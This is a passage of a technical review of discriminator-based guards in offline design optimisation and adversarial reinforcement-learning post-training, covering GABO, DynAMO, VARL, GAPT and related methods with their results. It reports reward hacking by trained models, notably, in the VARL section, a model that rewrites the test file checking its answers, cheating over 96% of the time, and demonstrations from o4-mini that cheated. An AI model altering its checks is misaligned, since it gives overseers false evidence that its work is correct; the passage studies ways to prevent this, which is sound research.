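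In practice, engineers limit the critic's slope by clipping its weights. After each training step, they reset any weight below −0.01 to −0.01 and any weight above 0.01 to 0.01. This technique comes from the Wasserstein generative adversarial network, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2017. Clipping caps the slope at some constant, but not necessarily at 1, and computing a network's exact maximum slope is generally intractable. The critic's values are therefore on an arbitrary scale, which makes it hard to choose how heavily to count them relative to the surrogate's.

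The Wasserstein distance also limits how much worse the surrogate can get. Suppose the surrogate's absolute error e(z) changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then −e/L is one of the functions over which the theorem takes its maximum, and so

average error over Q ≤ average error over P + L · W(P, Q).

A generator that stays close to the data therefore can't raise the average error by much. But L is unknown, and it can be very large where a small structural change has a large effect on a molecule. The bound also covers only the average error over Q, while the engineers will test the highest-scoring designs, where overestimates are concentrated.

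### Adaptive source critic regularisation

Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, require each candidate to look at least as familiar as the average labelled design:

maximise f(z) subject to c(z) ≥ c̄,

where c̄ is the critic's average over the labelled designs. This is a strict rule. If the critic's values are spread evenly around their average, half of the labelled designs themselves would fail it.

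An arbitrary optimiser can't easily enforce such a constraint, so the method replaces it with a price. It minimises the Lagrangian

ℒ(z; λ) = −f(z) + λ [c̄ − c(z)],

which is the same as maximising f(z) + λc(z). With λ = 0 the search has no guard, and with a very large λ it only imitates the data. The price works in both directions, so a design that looks more familiar than average earns a bonus, although the original constraint would have been indifferent to the extra familiarity.

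The standard theory of constrained optimisation recommends the λ that maximises g(λ), the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all designs. Finding that lowest value exactly would take a complete search for every λ. Yao and colleagues approximate it by writing λ = α/(1 − α) and trying 200 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each value, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw random encoded designs from a standard bell curve, and pick the one where the gradients of f and c, weighted by 1 − α and α, come closest to cancelling.
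2. Discard this α if the remaining gradient is too large.
3. Otherwise, compute −(1 − α)f(z) + α[c̄ − c(z)] for the chosen design.

The algorithm keeps the α that gives the largest result. This choice is a heuristic, because gradients cancel at peaks and saddle points as well as at minima. Multiplying the Lagrangian by 1 − α also changes which weight scores best. The random draws are justified only if encoded designs roughly follow the bell curve, as an autoencoder's training encourages them to. Yao and colleagues list this need for a known distribution as a limitation.

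GABO adds the guard to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the scores found so far and proposes designs likely to improve on them. It runs for 32 rounds of 64 designs. GAGA adds the guard to gradient ascent and moves 16 designs through 128 steps each, so both methods make 2,048 calls to the surrogate. Both choose a new α at every round or step and retrain the critic after every fourth one to separate the newest proposals from the labelled data. After the last round or step, they rank all 2,048 designs by penalised score. Each design keeps the score it received when it was proposed, so the final ranking compares scores computed with different critics and weights.

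### Results on eight tasks

Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods on eight tasks, with ten random seeds each. The Branin task uses a two-dimensional mathematical function. LogP is a search for a water-repelling molecule, and ChEMBL for one with a strong effect on a blood measurement. TF-Bind-8 is a search for a short DNA sequence that binds a protein, GFP for a brightly fluorescent protein, and UTR for a DNA sequence that increases gene expression. The D'Kitty task is to design the body shape of a four-legged robot, and the Warfarin task is to choose each patient's dose of a blood thinner. The datasets range from 441 molecules for ChEMBL to 140,000 sequences for UTR.

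When only one design could be tested, GABO ranked 3.8 on average across the tasks, and the next best method ranked 5.5. When 128 designs could be tested and only the best counted, GABO's average rank was 3.0. The next best method, which was made for biological sequences and ran on only five tasks, averaged 4.6. The table compares GABO with the same Bayesian optimisation without a guard, and higher values in it are better.

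| Task | Best labelled design | Unguarded, 1 test | GABO, 1 test | Unguarded, 128 tests | GABO, 128 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | −13.0 | −11.0 | −2.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| LogP | 11.3 | −52.5 | 21.3 | 135.3 | 122.1 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.942 | 0.954 |
| GFP | 3.53 | 1.43 | 3.60 | 2.26 | 3.74 |
| UTR | 7.12 | 5.65 | 7.51 | 8.26 | 8.36 |
| ChEMBL | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
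| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Warfarin | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

When only one design was tested, GABO's mean score beat the best labelled design on six of the eight tasks, more tasks than any other method managed. The spread across seeds weakens this result. On LogP the standard deviation was 33.2 around a mean of 21.3, so with ten seeds the lead over the best labelled molecule is about one standard error. The lead is more than two standard errors only on Branin, TF-Bind-8 and UTR, and on TF-Bind-8 the unguarded search did equally well. GABO came first on only one task in this setting, Branin. Its average rank was good because it seldom did badly, which is what one would hope for from a guard.

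The gradient version, GAGA, was less convincing. Its average rank with one test was better than plain gradient ascent's (7.4 against 9.0), but its mean on LogP was worse (−68.6 against −5.4). On TF-Bind-8 with 128 tests, it reached only 0.722, against 0.977 without the guard. On ChEMBL it scored −1.95 in every run. Plain gradient ascent and three other unguarded methods got the same score, and no fixed penalty weight changed it, so the critic probably didn't cause this failure, but it didn't prevent it either.

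For GFP, UTR and ChEMBL, the benchmark's "true" scores are predictions from a model trained on a larger, hidden dataset. A design that both this model and the surrogate overrate therefore counts as a success.

Choosing the weight adaptively helped GABO. With one test, its average rank was 1.9 in a comparison with five fixed weights, the best of which, α = 0.8, averaged 2.4. On LogP, every fixed weight gave a negative average. But α = 0.8 did better than the adaptive method on TF-Bind-8 and ChEMBL, and for GAGA the adaptive weight was hardly better than a fixed α of 0.5. On GFP, using the critic without the surrogate gave 3.74, compared with GABO's 3.60, so resembling the data was apparently enough on that task.

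Retraining the critic helped when only one design could be tested. GABO averaged 21.3 on LogP with retraining, but −55.6 with a critic trained once at the start. Across the eight tasks, Yao and colleagues report an average gain from retraining of 67% with one test and 0% with 128. GAGA didn't benefit in the same way, which they attribute to gradient ascent staying in one region, where a new critic differs little from the old one. The guard added 29% to the running time of Bayesian optimisation on LogP, a small burden compared with a laboratory test.

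### Rings in the LogP task

The LogP score is higher for molecules that repel water and are easy to make, and lower for those with certain ring structures. Among the 79,564 labelled molecules, 6.7% contain at least one carbon ring and 2.7% contain at least two. The surrogate's root-mean-square error was 4.6 over all the molecules, 16.5 over those with at least one ring and 25.5 over those with at least two.

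If we square these errors and weight them by frequency, the 2.7% of molecules with two or more rings account for about 83% of the total. The error on molecules without rings works out to about 1.8. An engineer who saw only the overall error of 4.6 would have no reason to expect trouble from rings.

The unguarded search's top molecule was a two-ring hydrocarbon with a poor true score. GABO's was a long hydrocarbon chain without rings that scored 22.1, almost twice the best score in the dataset. Yao and colleagues suggest that the unguarded search went wrong because the dataset had too few examples with rings. The error figures support this explanation, but they cover only one molecule from each method and don't include how often rings appeared among the other proposals.

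The guarded molecule is also unusual for the dataset, since no labelled molecule scored nearly as high. The critic steered the search away from rings, where the surrogate was unreliable, but let it extrapolate towards longer chains, where the surrogate's prediction happened to be accurate. A guard that only accepted close copies of labelled molecules would probably have prevented this improvement.

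### When a guard pays

With one test on LogP, the guard raised the average from −52.5 to 21.3. With 128 tests, the unguarded search scored 135.3 and the guarded search 122.1. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the unguarded search may not be better, but the guard's 74-point advantage had clearly disappeared.

The guard helps by improving the ranking. Yao and colleagues found that the true scores of all 2,048 proposals were distributed similarly with and without the guard, but the score used for ranking agreed better with the true score when the guard was used. Over five seeds, the distance covariance between the two scores, a measure of association that also detects curved relationships, rose from 0.392 to 0.535. Both searches therefore found good molecules, but GABO was more likely to put one at the top of its list.

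A better ranking helps most when few designs can be tested. Suppose each top-ranked design has a 5% chance of being good without a guard and a 50% chance with one, independently of the others. With one test, the guard raises the chance of finding a good design from 5% to 50%. With 128 tests, the chance is already 99.9% without the guard, so adding it makes almost no difference. It may still lower the rank of an exceptional outlier, because it favours designs similar to the labelled data.

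The 128-test figures also leave out failures, because they record only the best of the 128 results. This is reasonable for a laboratory that can screen molecules in parallel. On the Warfarin task, the unguarded search's score rises from 0.16 to 0.93 when it can try 128 doses, but a doctor can't give a patient 128 trial doses and keep the best. When each failure is expensive or harmful, the one-test results are more relevant, and the guarded search does better in those.

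GABO's advantage is also limited to its top-ranked designs. When Yao and colleagues tested the design at the 90th percentile of each method's own ranking, GABO's average rank was 7.9, behind five other methods. So an engineer who wants a batch of reliable designs can't assume the guard will provide one.

### DynAMO

A search that maximises one score tends to return many variants of the same design. This is a waste of tests if the variants share a flaw, such as toxicity, that the surrogate wasn't trained to predict. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025), in *Diversity By Design*, combined the critic with a term that encourages variety, and called the method DynAMO. It chooses the distribution q of proposed designs to maximise

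average of f over q − (β/τ) · KL(q‖p_τ),

while the critic's average over q may fall below its average over p_τ by at most W₀. Here p_τ is the labelled data weighted by exp(τ · score), so that better designs count for more. If the surrogate were exact and β and τ were both 1, as in the experiments, expanding the KL term would turn this objective into twice the average score plus the entropy of q, apart from a constant. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, so DynAMO pays the search for spreading its proposals across several good regions.

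DynAMO also replaces the 200-value search. Its designers derive a lower bound on the function that the penalty weight should maximise:

g(λ) ≥ β [λ(c̄ − W₀) − average of exp(λc − 1)],

where both averages of the critic are over p_τ. The right-hand side is concave in λ, so a simple gradient method finds its highest point. The result is exact for the bound, but not necessarily for the original problem. For example, adding a constant to the critic leaves the constraint unchanged but alters the λ that maximises the bound.

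The experiments, which covered six tasks with six optimisers and 128 tested designs, also tested the 2024 guard again. The guard raised the best score, averaged over the tasks, with all six optimisers. The gain was small with the two variants of Bayesian optimisation, where the score rose from 18.7 to 20.8 points above the best labelled design with the first and from 19.4 to 20.2 with the second. The guard also narrowed the search. With the first variant, it reduced diversity, measured as the average distance between proposed designs minus the same average for the dataset, from 47.1 to 30.0. DynAMO raised diversity to 74.2 and kept the best score at 20.7.

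DynAMO beat the 2024 guard with four of the six optimisers, by average rank on the best design. The median of its 128 designs is less competitive, according to its paper, which is a natural drawback of variety when a task has few good regions.

### Later guards

*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) presents LEON, which uses a critic to guard a language model's treatment proposals. The language model suggests new treatments based on medical reference material and its own earlier proposals with their scores. One constraint limits the Wasserstein distance from past treatments to W₀ = 1. Another limits the entropy of the proposals, on the assumption that a model is more certain of its answers when it keeps giving equivalent ones. DynAMO instead rewards entropy, because it is designed to produce a varied batch rather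 than one treatment per patient.

The penalty weight changes by a small step after each batch:

new λ = λ + 0.1 × (measured distance − W₀).

The guard's weight rises when the proposed treatments drift too far from the labelled data and falls when they are closer than they need to be, so no search over weights is needed. Across five tasks, with 100 patients in each, LEON had an average rank of 1.2 among 11 methods. On lung cancer, the benchmark's model predicted 32.7 months to the next treatment or death with LEON, against 29.3 with the next best method. On warfarin, LEON tied with unguarded Bayesian optimisation. In predicting adverse drug reactions, its loss was 12.4, against 1.4 for always giving the most common answer. LEON's designers attribute this to the imbalance of the patient data.

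LEON also had the reference material, so it is hard to say how much of its success comes from the critic. The critic also has a limitation here, because it takes only the treatment as input, not the patient. This protects privacy, but the tests moved the surrogate to a different population of patients, and the critic cannot detect when a common dose is given to an unfamiliar kind of patient.

*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds the guard into the surrogate itself. Its method, SPADE, uses the distance from a design to its nearest labelled neighbours instead of a discriminator. The training loss discourages predictions well above the neighbours' average score and requires the surrogate to be more uncertain about designs farther from their neighbours. The search then maximises a cautious estimate of the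 score, which is lower where the surrogate is more uncertain. However, the loss is computed on labelled designs, so the surrogate's caution in regions without labelled data depends on how well the network extrapolates.

### A less favourable comparison

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five tasks, with 128 tests and eight runs each. Both guarded methods ranked worse on average than their unguarded counterparts. GABO's average rank was 21.1, against 19.4 for unguarded Bayesian optimisation, and DynAMO with the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient ascent, averaged 23.0, against 12.0 for plain gradient ascent. GABO did well on one DNA task, scoring 0.926 against 0.802 for unguarded Bayesian optimisation, but it scored only 0.038 on Ant, a legged-robot task, where the best labelled design scored 0.565.

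These ranks count against the critic-based guards, but the comparison with unguarded Bayesian optimisation isn't like for like. Qian and colleagues ran GABO and DynAMO from their official code but took most of the other results, including those for unguarded Bayesian optimisation, from an earlier paper. On D'Kitty they obtained 0.719 for GABO, almost the same as the 0.72 its designers had reported. However, unguarded Bayesian optimisation scored 0.896 in the new comparison and only 0.72 in the original. GABO's designers may therefore have added their guard to a weak version of Bayesian optimisation, and these results don't show what it would add to the stronger one. The new comparison also used DynAMO with Adam, although DynAMO had scored higher with Bayesian optimisation.

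Qian and colleagues' method came first, with an average rank of 3.1. It also keeps the search near the data, but without a critic. It links labelled designs into short paths of mostly rising score, trains a generative model on these paths, and starts each new path from a labelled design. Qian and colleagues argue that a surrogate needs to be accurate only where the optimiser goes. They prove a bound for minimising a convex function by gradient descent. If the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most ζ at every point visited, the final result is worse than the best possible by at most ζ times the width of the search region, plus a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows. A critic tests only whether a design looks familiar, and the surrogate's gradient can be wrong at a familiar design.

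A surrogate trained to rank designs came second, with 4.8. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A search needs the surrogate to rank good designs above bad ones, whatever values it predicts for them. The paper's bound on the rate of ranking mistakes combines the rate on the training data, two terms for the surrogate's flexibility and the limited sample, and a term for the mismatch between the labelled designs and the near-best ones. The mismatch term dominates. When the best designs lie far from all the labelled ones, Lyu and colleagues find that no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. The search could then reach the best designs only under a weak guard, and it would have no reliable way to recognise them.

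## Training the discriminator alongside the generator

When only one design could be tested, retraining the critic during the search helped GABO. Retraining matters even more when the generator is also being trained, because every update changes what it produces. Engineers can alternate between training the discriminator on the generator's latest outputs and using the discriminator's output to reward the generator, much as in a generative adversarial network. This makes the discriminator harder to exploit, but the generator has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

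### Why a frozen discriminator goes stale

A discriminator learns how the reference data differ from the generator's outputs at the time of training. In the earlier example of two bell curves, the reference data are centred on 1 and the generator's outputs on −1, so the ideal log-odds are 2x. If engineers freeze this discriminator and reward the generator with its log-odds, increasing x always increases the reward, so the generator's outputs move right and continue past the reference data. An output at x = 10 gets log-odds of 20, although the reference data contain practically nothing like it. The discriminator never learned to penalize outputs that are too large because the generator produced none in the training set.

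Retraining the discriminator corrects this. Once the generator's outputs are centred on 3, the ideal log-odds become 4 − 2x. These fall as x grows, which pushes the outputs back towards 1.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen discriminator with one updated during training. They trained small language models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and its score is the student's reward. In the frozen version, the student first spent one epoch (a pass through the data) copying the teacher, and the discriminator then trained for two epochs on that student's answers. After about 300 steps of training against the frozen discriminator, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while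 the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. With an updated discriminator, training ran for thousands of steps without a similar failure.

Updating the discriminator did not remove all drift. The largest student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, and Ye and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model partly for acceptable length. Some designers still prefer a fixed guard, such as the Auditor, which they train adversarially and then freeze.

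### What updating costs

Updating the discriminator during training can change the reward for the same output from one step to the next. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give an example with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student 20%, so the ideal log-odds favour A over B by log 16, or 2.8. The gap falls to 1.4 when the student gives A half the time, and to zero when the student gives A 80% of the time. The reward should behave this way, but a temporary swing in the student's latest answers also changes it.

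A discriminator that learns much faster than the generator also causes a problem, because its rewards barely distinguish better outputs from worse ones. A common adversarial reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that an output is real. A small increase in the log-odds of D raises this reward by half as much at D = 0.5, but by only a hundredth as much at D = 0.01. If the discriminator recognises every output as generated, all the rewards are close to zero, even for outputs that came closer to the reference data.

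Using the log-odds as the reward avoids this flattening, but the differences between outputs can still shrink. Many of these systems use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, point out that training the discriminator does nothing to preserve the differences within a group. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so for a given average student score it is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. In one of their runs, about 8.5% of groups had a standard deviation below 15% of the overall one. Dividing by such a small number magnifies noise, because two answers that score 0.01 and 0.02 produce practically the same update as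 two that score 1 and 2.

Updating a discriminator can also make it stop penalising earlier faults. In the bell-curve example, the discriminator retrained on outputs around 3 gives log-odds of 6 at x = −1, where the generator started, and only 2 at the centre of the reference data. It would reward the original fault more than a typical real example, so the generator could swing from one side of the reference data to the other. Ma and colleagues describe a language model that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. Its newest answers contain no invented facts for the discriminator to train on, so the discriminator may stop penalising invented facts, although the model could produce them again.

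The obvious remedy is replay, which keeps some older outputs in the discriminator's training data. If half of the generated examples are near −1 and half are near 3, the ideal log-odds are 2 at x = 1 and about −1.3 at both −1 and 3. The reward then rises towards the reference data from either side.

### Live music accompaniment

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords under a melody while a musician performs it. The model has to choose each chord without knowing the melody's next note. It first learned to predict the chords in collections of pop and folk songs, and was then trained by reinforcement learning. The main reward came from several learned scorers that estimate how well the chords fit the melody. Optimising their scores led the model to hack the reward by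 repeating a few simple chords that fitted well but soon became dull.

Their method, generative adversarial post-training (GAPT), adds a discriminator trained to tell the model's chord sequences from those in the song collections. The scorers learned from the same collections, so these are suitable reference data for a guard. The total reward is

R = R_coherence + R_rules − log(1 − D).

R_coherence comes from the learned scorers, and R_rules penalises faults such as invalid output, long silences and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The adversarial term is 0.69 when D = 0.5 and 2.3 when D = 0.9.

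Wu and colleagues limit how quickly the discriminator learns. During a warm-up of 200 generator updates, they update the discriminator once after every five, or 40 times in all. After that, they update it only if the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three generator updates, exceeds 1.0. An output earns a reward of 1.0 when D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is real, equals 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The discriminator therefore stays frozen until it typically rates the generated music as more likely real than not. They updated it only 27 times during the remaining 800 generator updates. They also use label smoothing, which sets the training targets slightly short of 0 and 1, to discourage extreme confidence.

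The evaluation measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord being played. It measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set of chord sequences. The table gives results on test songs from the training collections and on Wikifonia, a collection the chord model was not trained on.

| Source of chords | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
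|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| GAPT without the adversarial term | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The two GAPT versions differ only in the adversarial term, so this comparison isolates the discriminator's effect. Without the discriminator, reinforcement learning improved harmony but reduced diversity on the test songs by almost a third, even though training included a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. Adding the discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity. Over three random seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with it and 20.9 without, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.1. The 0.02 gain in harmony is less certain because it is about as large as the variation between seeds. The discriminator also raised diversity from 16.9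 to 26.6 in training with a form of GRPO, so the benefit doesn't depend on one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Wu and colleagues also asked 12 experienced musicians to play with three systems: GAPT, the model before reinforcement learning, and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. The musicians did not know which system they were playing with, and the order varied. They rated each system from 1 to 5 on how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average on all three questions, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

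The study can't show how much of this lead comes from the discriminator. The ReaLchords version had trained on only one of GAPT's three song collections, and it lacked the entropy term, a bonus for varied output. Either difference could have made its playing more repetitive. The musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacks only the adversarial term, so the evidence for the discriminator itself comes from simulation.

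The model still needed explicit rules alongside the discriminator. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rule penalties, it produced invalid chord sequences, which a discriminator trained on real songs should easily recognise. A likely reason is that the adversarial reward, −log(1 − D), never falls below zero. An obviously generated output loses this bonus but receives no penalty, and a high coherence reward can make up the difference. In the full system, doubling the weight of the adversarial term reduced harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not improve diversity.

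### VARL

Multiplying the main reward by the discriminator's probability closes this loophole. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this in VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer is

R = V × D,

where V is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check, such as a program's unit tests, and 0 if it fails. D is the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations, which are usually human-written. A failing answer earns nothing, however human it looks. A passing answer earns almost nothing if the discriminator is confident that the model wrote it.

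Using D as the reward for passing answers, instead of the log-odds, keeps them above failing answers, which get 0. A passing answer with D = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, but its log-odds would be −1.4. The average reward is the pass rate times the average D of the passing answers, so a higher pass rate always increases it if the passing answers look equally human.

The discriminator trains only on generated answers that pass the check. If it also trained on failures, it could tell the two sources apart by spotting errors, which the check already does. Engineers can also restrict its input to chosen features. For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator only the problem and the code before and after the fix, without the model's reasoning.

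Two replay buffers protect against forgetting. One holds the most recent passing answers, and the other holds a roughly uniform random sample of all passing answers since the start of training. Each supplies half of the generated examples. To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, VARL updates it only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80%. It is still stronger than GAPT's discriminator, which GAPT updates only when the generated music usually passes for real. VARL also trains the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the generator starts to learn.

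The experiments covered three tasks. The baselines were a model trained to imitate the demonstrations, one trained by reinforcement learning on the check alone, and one trained on the discriminator alone.

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues trained models on 22,000 faulty programs with human corrections and tested them on 500 more. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%. Training on the check alone achieved similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. The imitation and discriminator-only models also made small edits, but they improved little at fixing bugs.

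In story writing, the check was a language model that compared each story with a human one. A stronger judge, used only for evaluation, preferred VARL's stories to the human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training on the check alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. VARL's stories were closer to the human ones in features such as tone and pacing.

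The third task is the most direct test of reward hacking. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns both a solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the test. A model trained on the check alone quickly learned to do this, and its cheating rate stayed above 96% at all three KL penalty strengths tried, including zero. The model trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost matching that of a model trained with a check it couldn't alter. Cheating increased around step 30 of VARL's training, then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it had become common.

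Here the demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. A generator that matched them exactly would also cheat about 10% of the time, so imitation alone doesn't explain the 1% rate. The buffer of older answers may have helped by preserving examples from the early burst of cheating. If most of the demonstrations had cheated, the discriminator would probably have encouraged cheating.

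Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them made little difference to bug fixing but worked much worse on the number task. This is because, under addition, a cheating answer that the discriminator recognises still gets a reward of about 1 (V = 1, D near 0), while an honest attempt that fails gets only 0.5 (V = 0, D = 0.5). Under multiplication, both get about 0, and only an answer that passes and resembles the demonstrations gets a substantial reward.

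### Image generators

Image generators can also hack learned measures of human taste. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-GRPO, a method that uses the scorer itself as the discriminator. It starts with PickScore, a scorer trained on people's choices between images. When generated images score higher on average than reference images, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to favour the references. This rule can't distinguish hacking from real progress, so it may hold back a generator that has become better than its references.

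Optimising PickScore without this safeguard raised the average score from 21.70 to 22.82. Adv-GRPO reached 22.78, and human evaluators preferred its images for quality in 70% of comparisons with the unguarded version. With a KL penalty instead, the score rose only to 21.84. Some of PickScore's bias remained, since Adv-GRPO's images still tended to be lower in quality than the original generator's, although evaluators preferred them for beauty.

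In a second version, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINO, a general-purpose image model whose weights stayed fixed. The suitable ratio of discriminator to generator updates varies by system. Mao and colleagues updated their classifier ten times for each generator update, while GAPT's warm-up updated the discriminator once for every five generator updates. A small classifier on fixed features has less capacity to overpower the generator, which may be why they could update it so often.

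*AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that produce an image in two or four steps instead of several dozen. The discriminator evaluates partly finished images as well as final ones. Early in training, the generator's images are too poor for useful rewards, so the method does more ordinary distillation (training a fast model to match a slower one) before it relies on reinforcement learning. On DPG-Bench, which tests how well images follow detailed descriptions, the four-step model scored 84.65, compared with 84.55 for the original 40-step model and 82.38 for a four-step model distilled without reinforcement learning.

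AdvDMD's result of 84.65 reflects more than the discriminator, since it matches the figure for a version that also used two fixed scorers. With the discriminator as the only reward, the figure was 84.06. In Wang and colleagues' example of reward hacking with fixed scorers, optimising one measure of human preference raised it from 0.282 to 0.324, while a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.14 to 3.91. But the starting figures came from the 40-step model, and the optimised run used four steps without distillation. The smaller number of steps may explain some of the loss in quality, so the experiment is weak evidence for updating the scorer.

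### Evidence for the stabilisers

Warm-up prevents one model from starting far ahead of the other. Ye and colleagues tested it by removing the student's warm-up and the discriminator's warm-up separately. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with both, 49.7 without its own and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Imitating the teacher alone gave 49.2, so the adversarial stage did not help when the discriminator had no warm-up. Another language model assigned these scores, but they are direct evidence that warm-up helps.

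Limits on the discriminator's updates are meant to keep it from overpowering the generator, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Ye and colleagues found that, with a 3-billion-parameter student, increasing the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. This fits the concern about strong discriminators, but it does not test an update rule. The ablations of GAPT and VARL vary settings such as the reward weights and the discriminator's input, but not the thresholds of 1.0 and 80%. Those thresholds worked in their own systems, but it isn't known how much the results depend on them.

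Weakening the discriminator is not enough by itself to improve the generator. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) trained a robot-control model to imitate a more capable one at placing objects on a plate. The imitating model started with a success rate of 26.2%. With 100 discriminator updates per step, the discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8%, and the robot's success rate was 25.4%. Fewer updates, a lower learning rate and label smoothing lowered the discriminator's accuracy to between 70% and 80%, but the success rate stayed at about 26%. Another version, with replay and a log-odds reward, did no better.

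Success rose to 68.8% only in a run that kept the same discriminator recipe but used a learning rate 25 times higher for the robot's model. The runs also differed in length and covered a single task, so they don't prove that the learning rate was the cause. They show that a generator can learn nothing even when its discriminator is moderately accurate. In another run, Zhu and Wang rewarded the robot at random, and its success rate during training still peaked at 42%, so a temporary rise in a training curve is poor evidence that an adversarial reward works.

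The evidence is strongest for replay, because Ma and colleagues varied it while keeping the amount of discriminator training fixed. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training, while still training the student only on its newest answers. Across two student models, three judges and four benchmarks, this raised average win rates by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers also varied less, and it fell below chance once instead of six times. When accuracy is below chance, the discriminator scores the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not, so its reward is likely to push the student away from the teacher's answers.

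Old examples also bias the reward. Suppose the student in the earlier example has reached the teacher's 80% share of A answers, but half of the discriminator's generated examples date from when the student's share was 50%. The ideal log-odds are still 0.77 higher for A, which pushes the student past the teacher. The proof by Ma and colleagues that replay makes the reward more accurate assumes that the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. Their pool keeps only recent comparisons, which limits the bias but eventually removes examples of old faults. VARL's second buffer keeps examples from all of training, which risks a larger bias.

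Cui and colleagues add a loss to prevent nearly equal scores within a group. It pulls each group's sorted scores towards evenly spaced percentiles of a bell curve. The share of groups with very little spread fell from about 8.5% to less than 2%, and in all the groups that still had very little spread, the eight answers were identical. They also report better results on their benchmarks. However, the loss spreads the scores even when the answers are equally good, so a wider spread alone is not evidence of a better ranking.

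Restricting the discriminator's input prevents it from relying on shortcuts, and two direct comparisons support this. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator full stories instead of short descriptions of their plot, style and tone, it relied heavily on length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short, and their win rate during training was lower. In the music experiments, giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced diversity on the test songs from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra input made it easier to memorise particular songs. However, because GAPT's discriminator receives only the chords, it can't detect chords that are realistic in themselves but wrong for the melody, so the coherence scorers have to catch those.

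## Reducing the reward of suspect answers one by one

VARL multiplies the result of an automatic check by a discriminator's output. This also works with a learned reward model, where no automatic check exists. The multiplication is meant to cut the rewards of suspect answers much more than those of trusted ones, whereas a KL term penalizes every departure from the starting model.

### Gates and KL penalties

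With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal result of training gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting model and R the reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a sound answer with a reward of 0.8 and an exploit, an answer that earns a high reward without deserving it, with a reward of 0.9. At λ = 0.05, the ideal trained model prefers the exploit by e², or about 7 to 1. A stronger penalty brings this ratio closer to 1 to 1, where it started, but can't push it any further. It also shrinks every legitimate improvement.

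Now suppose a gate multiplies the sound answer's reward by 0.67 and the exploit's by 0.04. The rewards become 0.54 and 0.04, and the ideal model is about 22,000 times as likely to give the sound answer as the exploit. Real training stops long before reaching such a ratio, but it now moves the model toward the sound answer.

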